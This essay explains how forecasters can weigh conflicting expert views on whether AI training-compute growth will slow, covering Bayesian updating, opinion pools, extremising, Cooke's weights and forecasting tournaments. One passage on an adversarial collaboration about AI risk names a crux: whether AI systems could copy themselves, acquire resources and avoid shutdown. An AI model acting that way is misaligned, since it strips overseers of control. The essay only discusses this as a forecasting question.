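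Amodei's record is mixed. In 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. In February 2026 he said this had happened at Anthropic and some other places. Yet Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that Claude's share of merged code was more than 80 per cent in May. That could still mean 90 per cent, and merged code is not all the code written, but the figure is weak evidence that the forecast came true on time. He also guessed that Anthropic's tenfold yearly revenue growth would slow somewhat in 2026. By his account, annualized revenue had reached $9–10 billion by the end of 2025. Ten months later it was $81 billion, so growth had been faster than tenfold a year.

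Pachocki knows more than almost anyone about the losses he describes, and OpenAI published them even though, as Hindustan Times notes, developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets. This makes his account more credible than a vague claim of progress, although impressive figures can also help a company attract investors and staff.

Sutskever's inside knowledge is harder to judge. He told Patel that he had ideas about the missing principle but could not discuss them freely, and his information about rivals' training came partly from Twitter. His company, SSI, also needs research to matter more than scale. When Patel pointed out that OpenAI reportedly spent more on experiments in a year than SSI's entire $3 billion in funding, Sutskever replied that rivals have to spread their compute over many projects and products.

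SSI has since become better funded. It gained access to Nvidia's new chips in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put its funding at $7 billion and said it might soon show a product. A model that matched the best models with far less compute would be much stronger evidence for Sutskever's view than any of his public statements.

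LeCun has made at least one prediction that outsiders could check. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023, chatbots were correctly answering questions about situations like this. He may still be right about human-level AI, but he underestimated how much text can teach a model about the physical world.

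In December 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not be able to do at least eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. At those odds, the bet is worth taking for Marcus if he thinks there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that AI will fall short, and for Brundage if he thinks there is more than a 10 in 11 chance that it will succeed. The bet is therefore evidence that Brundage was very confident, but not that Marcus was.

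## How should a forecaster update when experts conflict?

A forecaster can avoid the kind of confusion that arose between Vinyals and Sutskever by writing down one question before listening to anyone, with rules clear enough for a stranger to settle it. For the economic limit, a suitable question is whether the compute used in the largest known training run will grow by less than a factor of two a year, on average, over 2027–2029, for reasons other than safety or law. At that rate, the largest run behind any model released by the end of 2029 would use less than eight times the compute of the largest one by the end of 2026. At the recent pace of four- to fivefold a year, it would use 64 to 125 times as much.

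The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* shows how to settle such a question. It asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. The organisers will rely first on developers' statements about their training compute, then on Epoch AI's estimates. If they have neither, they will consult experts and other research organisations.

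A question about growth should count reinforcement learning as part of training compute, because otherwise a developer could seem to stop scaling when it had only moved money from one stage to another. The same organisation should estimate compute for the first and last runs by the same method. The question is void if a safety or legal halt holds back the largest runs, so the forecast is conditional on no such halt. Named judges should decide whether a halt qualifies.

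Even with these rules, a yes resolution would not prove that scaling had reached its economic limit. A chip shortage could produce the same result, and so could secrecy, because a run doesn't count as known if nobody outside the company can estimate it.

### A prior from trends

The prior is the probability a forecaster gives before hearing the experts. Cost trends suggest that a slowdown this large is less likely than not. Compute per dollar improves about 1.4-fold a year, so a developer could double its largest run every year by spending 1.4 times as much each time. After three years it would be spending a little under three times as much, whereas training costs have recently grown 3.5-fold in a single year.

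Revenue trends support the same conclusion. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that if leading developers kept tripling their revenue each year, it would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, roughly the investment Epoch expects the largest models of 2030 to need.

Other trends make a slowdown more likely. A developer gains little from extending a training run beyond a certain length, because a rival that starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* puts the economic limit at about nine months and estimates that frontier runs will reach it around 2027 (90 per cent interval 2025 to 2029). Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If that share is of logarithmic growth, fourfold yearly growth would have been 2.5-fold without longer runs, and fivefold growth would have been 2.9-fold. Both rates are still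 above two, but they leave less margin for other problems, such as slow growth in the world's chip supply or a shortage of text.

Laplace's rule, applied to the record of earlier forecasts, gives a rough check. It put the chance of reaching the limit at 10 to 20 per cent for the next year, which implies 18 to 33 per cent over two years. The third year matters less, because at 4.5-fold annual growth the largest run would pass the eightfold mark after about 17 months, and a limit that arrived in 2029 would then come too late for the question to resolve yes. With some allowance for a gradual slowdown, 30 per cent is a reasonable illustrative prior. If there is also a 20 per cent chance of a qualifying halt, the unconditional probability of an economic or physical slowdown is 24 per cent.

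### What a statement is worth

A forecaster can now treat each expert's statement as evidence. Its likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing the statement if a slowdown is coming, divided by the probability of hearing it if no slowdown is coming. Bayes' rule then gives

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 30 per cent corresponds to odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Suppose a senior researcher at a leading developer says there is no wall. Such researchers would usually say this even if a slowdown were coming, because they can't see it yet or because their employer needs investors' confidence. Then one of the pioneers of scaling expresses doubt. The numbers here are illustrative.

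| Evidence | Probability if a slowdown is coming | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 30% |
| Insider says "no wall" | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 27% |
| Then a pioneer expresses doubt | 30% | 10% | 3 | 52% |
| The same doubt, if the pioneer sells an alternative | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 35% |

The insider's remark barely changes the forecast because we expected to hear it in either case. If the insider had declined to say it, the likelihood ratio would have been 20 to 5, and the forecast would have risen from 30 to 63 per cent. Beforehand, the forecast has a 90.5 per cent chance of falling slightly and a 9.5 per cent chance of rising sharply. Weighted by these chances, the two possible forecasts must average 30 per cent, so a forecaster who expects to become more worried whatever the insider does has made a mistake.

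Motives are often unclear. If the pioneer is equally likely to be disinterested or to be promoting a rival approach, the probability of hearing the doubt if there is no slowdown is 15 per cent, the average of 10 and 20. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which gives a forecast of 42 per cent.

The ratio also depends on the question. Sutskever's doubts are about reaching human-level learning, so someone with his views could express them whether or not developers keep enlarging their runs until 2029. For this question, a ratio of 3 would be much too high for such a remark, and one close to 1 would be better.

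### Costly statements and repeated ones

A statement against the speaker's interest is more informative than one that serves it, because people say things that serve their interests whether or not those things are true. Sutskever's clarification that scaling would keep bringing improvements did nothing to help his company, which was founded on the need for new ideas. It is therefore better evidence for continued progress than the same claim from someone selling access to the largest model.

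Actions can be even stronger evidence. Suppose a developer pays a large penalty to cancel a data centre. That might be 10 per cent likely if a slowdown is coming and 2 per cent likely if not. The cancellation would then be five times as likely with a slowdown as without one, which is enough to raise the forecast of a slowdown from 30 to 68 per cent, even though the cancellation was unlikely in both cases.

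A disclosure is especially informative if it would harm the speaker more when false than when true. Anthropic's prospectus meets this test fairly well, because a company that misleads investors in such a document risks legal penalties. OpenAI's loss figures meet it less clearly. Publishing them gave rivals useful information, but that would have hurt OpenAI about as much if the numbers had been flattering or slightly wrong. The figures deserve weight mainly because Microsoft could test its own model on the same code.

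Repetition can make weak evidence look overwhelming. If five journalists each report disappointing results and a forecaster gives each article a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio is 243 and the forecast rises from 30 to 99 per cent. If all five articles rely on the same leaked memo, the correct combined ratio is 3 and the forecast is 56 per cent.

The general rule is to ask how likely the second article was, given that the first had already appeared. If other newspapers would repeat the story nine times in ten whether or not a slowdown was coming, the repetition has a ratio of 1. A report based on interviews with separate employees adds some evidence. If it is 90 per cent likely with a slowdown and 60 per cent likely without one, its ratio is 1.5, and the forecast rises from 56 to 66 per cent. The Orion reports of 2024 probably belong in this middle group, because several outlets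 had their own sources, but those sources may have been describing the same training run.

### Combining three forecasts

Some experts give a probability, which already reflects their view of the evidence. A forecaster can combine several of these, such as three people's estimates of 10, 30 and 60 per cent for the chance of a slowdown, using a rule called an opinion pool. Such rules are the subject of Elkin and Pettigrew's book *Opinion Pooling*.

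The simplest way to pool the forecasts is to take their mean, which is 33 per cent. Another way is to take the geometric mean of their odds. The forecasts convert to odds of 0.11, 0.43 and 1.5, and the cube root of their product is 0.415, which corresponds to a probability of 29 per cent. Extremising then moves the result further from 50 per cent. With an exponent of 1.5, the odds become 0.415^1.5, or 0.267, and the probability falls to 21 per cent.

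| Rule | Result | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 33% | One source is right, but nobody knows which |
| Geometric mean of odds | 29% | Everyone has weighed the evidence with care |
| Geometric mean of odds, with exponent 1.5 | 21% | Everyone started from 50% and has different information |

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that the average of the experts' probabilities is the right answer if one expert has used all the available information well, the others add nothing, and we can't tell which expert is which. Its other objection is that the geometric rule can give inconsistent answers. For example, three experts might each give 50 per cent to a different one of three possible outcomes and 25 per cent to each of the others. The geometric rule then gives each outcome 32.5 per cent, which adds up to 97.5 per cent even though one of the outcomes must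 happen.

This matters here because a fuller version of the question has three outcomes: continued growth, a slowdown for economic or physical reasons, and a slowdown after a safety or legal halt. A forecaster can rescale the pooled figures to add up to 100 per cent. The essay's objection is that the probability of one outcome would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the others.

A single careless forecast can distort the arithmetic mean. A commenter on the essay imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and one who puts it at 1 in 10. Their mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket seem worth buying. Another commenter replies that the outlier is sometimes the only person who has looked up the answer. The geometric mean also has a weakness, because a single forecast of zero makes the pooled probability zero.

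One advantage of the geometric mean is that forecasters who agree on the likelihood ratio of new evidence get the same answer whether they update before or after pooling their forecasts. If all three forecasters agree on a likelihood ratio of 3, the geometric mean gives 55 per cent either way. The mean of probabilities gives 54 per cent if they update first and 60 per cent if they pool first. This makes the geometric mean the more natural choice for someone who expects to keep updating.

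The geometric mean of odds has also done well in practice. Another commenter on the essay notes that on individual yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the median and the geometric mean of odds (equivalent to averaging log odds) have consistently beaten the mean of probabilities. For the scaling question, with forecasts between 10 and 60 per cent, the choice of method changes the result by only four percentage points, but it matters more when a forecaster is nearly certain.

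### When extremising misleads

Extremising can be right when forecasters have different information. If everyone starts at 50 per cent and two experts independently find evidence that lowers their forecasts to 25 per cent, each expert's evidence is 3 to 1 against the claim. The combined evidence is 9 to 1 against, so the correct forecast is 10 per cent, lower than either expert's own. But if everyone started at 10 per cent and both experts independently rose to 25 per cent, their evidence favours the claim and the correct forecast is 50 per cent.

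The starting point therefore determines whether extremising should raise or lower the average forecast. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a place where it rains on 20 per cent of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30 per cent, the forecasters have found signs of rain, so extremising should raise the figure. Moving it away from 50 per cent would lower it.

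The same mistake would be easy to make with the scaling forecasts. Their geometric mean is 29 per cent. With an exponent of 1.5, the result depends heavily on the starting point:

| Common starting point | Extremised forecast |
|---|---|
| 15% | 39% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 50% | 21% |

If the forecasters all started from the 30 per cent prior, their combined information hardly moves it, so extremising should barely change the forecast. The 21 per cent figure makes sense only if they started from even odds, and the trends don't support starting there.

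Two theoretical results support extremising under certain conditions. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that when forecasters have different information, a small push towards the extremes is more likely to help than to hurt. Neyman and Roughgarden's *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) proves that stretching an average by a fixed factor can beat plain averaging, and derives a suitable factor. That result is for estimates of quantities, so applying the factor to probabilities requires a further assumption.

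Public forecasts about scaling rarely meet the conditions for extremising. Most outsiders have read the same interviews and seen the same OpenAI chart, so their agreement reflects shared information. Some may also be overconfident already. The safest default is to take the geometric mean of their forecasts without extremising it, unless the same group has a record of being too cautious.

### Weighting people by their record

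Roger Cooke's Classical Model gives more weight to experts who have judged their own uncertainty well. The organiser first asks seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each seed question and for the question of real interest, the experts give a range of possible values with probabilities attached.

Cooke scores the answers on calibration and informativeness. Calibration measures whether the truth falls inside an expert's ranges as often as it should, such as a quarter of the time for 25 per cent ranges (*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, 2020). Informativeness is higher when the ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but anyone whose performance is below a chosen threshold gets a weight of zero (*Aggregating predictions from experts*,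 2019).

Someone with well-calibrated 90 per cent ranges should miss about one seed question in ten. Their chance of missing five or more out of ten is only about 1 in 600, so an expert who misses that many would probably get almost no weight, however narrow their ranges were.

The evidence for the method is good but easy to overstate. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison by Cooke and Goossens across 45 studies. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of them, and beat both equal weights and reliance on the single best expert in 27. But Cooke and Goossens used the same formula and seed questions to set the weights and to score the results, which could make the weights look better than they would on new questions.

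A fairer test is to set the weights without using the question being tested. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) did this with the studies' database, leaving out one seed question at a time, and compared the results with those of a new Bayesian method. The new method usually beat Cooke's weights, equal weights and a randomly chosen expert. Its advantage was smallest over Cooke's weights, which suggests that Cooke's weights still did better than equal weights on questions not used to set them.

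Other studies have found that equal weights do as well or only slightly worse. Part of the problem is the small number of seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation* cites Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten questions are too few to tell whether an expert is well calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Related questions add to the problem because one surprise can make several answers wrong. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence.

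Questions about AI are closely related, since an unexpectedly strong model raises scores on many benchmarks at once. There are also few past forecasts to score, because most of the leading researchers have made no dated forecast with a probability. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes a tournament with better seed questions, which asked in 2022 how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. For now, a forecaster could use past accuracy to adjust equal weights a little, but there isn't enough data to give any expert zero weight.

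### Should equally good judges split the difference?

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. They have asked what epistemic peers should do when they reach different conclusions.

David Christensen, in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), imagines two friends working out their shares of a restaurant bill. Both are good at arithmetic, but one gets $43 and the other $45. Neither had any reason beforehand to think the other more likely to make a mistake, so each should become about as confident in the other's answer as in their own. The same would not hold for an answer of $450, which must be wrong because it is more than the whole bill.

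Adam Elga states the principle more generally in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). When you discover a disagreement, the probability you give to being right should equal the probability you would have given beforehand to being right in a disagreement of that kind. For peers, that is 50 per cent, which is why philosophers call this the equal-weight view. The rule also covers unequal judges. If you would have expected an OpenAI researcher to be right in nine out of ten disagreements with you about OpenAI's training losses, you should give the researcher a 90 per cent chance of being right, rather than 50 per cent.

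Thomas Kelly replied in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that the equal-weight view leaves out the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20 per cent, and one person gives 20 per cent while a peer gives 80. Under the equal-weight view, both should move to about 50 per cent, even though the first person judged the evidence correctly. Kelly thinks that the peer's opinion is also evidence, but that the person who reasoned well may be entitled to move less.

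Kelly's objection is stronger when both people are wrong. If they give 70 and 90 per cent on the same evidence and split the difference, 80 per cent seems reasonable on the equal-weight view, even though agreeing can't turn two misreadings into a good judgement. Defenders can answer that the view only covers how people should respond to the disagreement, and doesn't excuse the mistakes they made before it. Kelly's reply is also hard to apply in practice, because someone who has misread the evidence usually feels just as sure as someone who has read it correctly.

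The dispute over Chinchilla's constants is a case where Kelly's advice works well. Averaging the original fit with Besiroglu and colleagues' correction would have kept part of an error that refitting the data exposed. When someone can check the reasoning like this, checking is much better than averaging.

Nobody can yet run a similar check on whether models' poor generalisation will limit their value, so equal weights are more reasonable on that question, at least between people with similar knowledge. However, the scaling researchers do not always have similar knowledge, since some have seen unpublished results. It therefore makes sense to give Pachocki more weight on pretraining loss than on whether investors will get their money back.

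### How forecasters have done on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tested whether AI experts or trained forecasters make better predictions about AI. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions). FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with what happened. On four AI questions, both groups expected much slower progress than occurred.

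| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave the actual outcomes about 2.5 times as much probability as the other group did. That is a reason to give AI experts somewhat more weight on AI, but the four results should not count as four independent pieces of evidence, because they share a cause, the unexpectedly fast progress of language models. Across all 38 resolved questions, on subjects from climate to weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

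The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat a simple program that extended existing trends. That is a good reason to start with trends and adjust them using experts' opinions. However, extending trends is bound to miss the moment when a trend ends, which is an obvious weakness for the scaling question.

Forecasters who expected fast progress predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

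| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (1 = human experts' level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, office tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

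The revenue error matters most for the economic limit. It arose partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But many of them assumed growth of threefold at most, which would have given about $19 billion even from a better starting figure of $6.4 billion. That is still far too low, since revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate overall than those who expected them later, so expecting rapid long-term progress was a poor guide to accuracy about the next year.

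Since 2025 FRI has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A commenter points out that GPT-5.2 solved five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had between them already solved three of these. The experts were still too cautious, but their error was smaller than the gap of several years suggests.

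The panel's closest forecast to the scaling question is about power. Its median expert expected the world's very large data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, or about 17 per cent a year. These centres also do other work, so the power used for AI could grow much faster. Even so, if the forecast is right, it will be hard to keep enlarging training runs at the recent pace. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, so it would be a mistake to treat this forecast as a ceiling.

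Reporting only a panel's median can also make a forecast sound far more certain than the panel is, because the median leaves out both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each accounted for about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts.

Wording can distort the results too. In an early LEAP question, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge events, then reported the answers as if they were ordinary probabilities of the events. Readers noticed, and FRI revised both its report and its post *Introducing LEAP*, according to an update to the post. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first time the panel answered one of its 2025 questions again. Repeating questions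 shows whether experts change their minds as evidence arrives, which interviews seldom do.

AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on some tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several are statistically level with superforecasters, though the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points a question, a gap well within chance. A team of all 274 systems did much worse, finishing 12.08 points behind. That supports choosing forecasters by their record, as Cooke does, provided the organisers didn't use the same questions to pick the ten best systems.

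An AI system's forecast about scaling would be a useful extra opinion, but it shouldn't count as independent because the system has learned from the same articles and interviews as everyone else.

### What happens when the camps talk

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has also tried to resolve a deep disagreement directly. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how FRI brought together 22 people with opposing views on whether AI threatens humanity in April and May 2023. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent.

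The participants discussed their reasons and looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the version published in *Risk Analysis*, presents the work as exploring the limits of this approach.

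The project showed where the groups disagreed, though it did not bring them to agreement. When asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the probability at 30 per cent and the concerned group at 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become dangerous and how extreme the harm would be.

The same method could help with scaling, but good evidence doesn't necessarily bring forecasts closer together. Suppose an optimist puts the chance of a slowdown at 15 per cent and a sceptic puts it at 60. They agree that a training run of more than 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2027 is 20 per cent likely if a slowdown is coming and 70 per cent likely if not. If the run happens, their forecasts fall to 5 and 30 per cent. If it doesn't, they rise to 32 and 80 per cent, slightly further apart than before.

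Both people have updated correctly in each case. Because they agree on the likelihood ratio, the sceptic's odds remain 8.5 times the optimist's whatever happens. Only strong evidence, or a lot of it, can bring their probabilities close together. To close the gap sooner, they would have to find out why their priors differ, perhaps by comparing how much revenue each expects the next model to earn.
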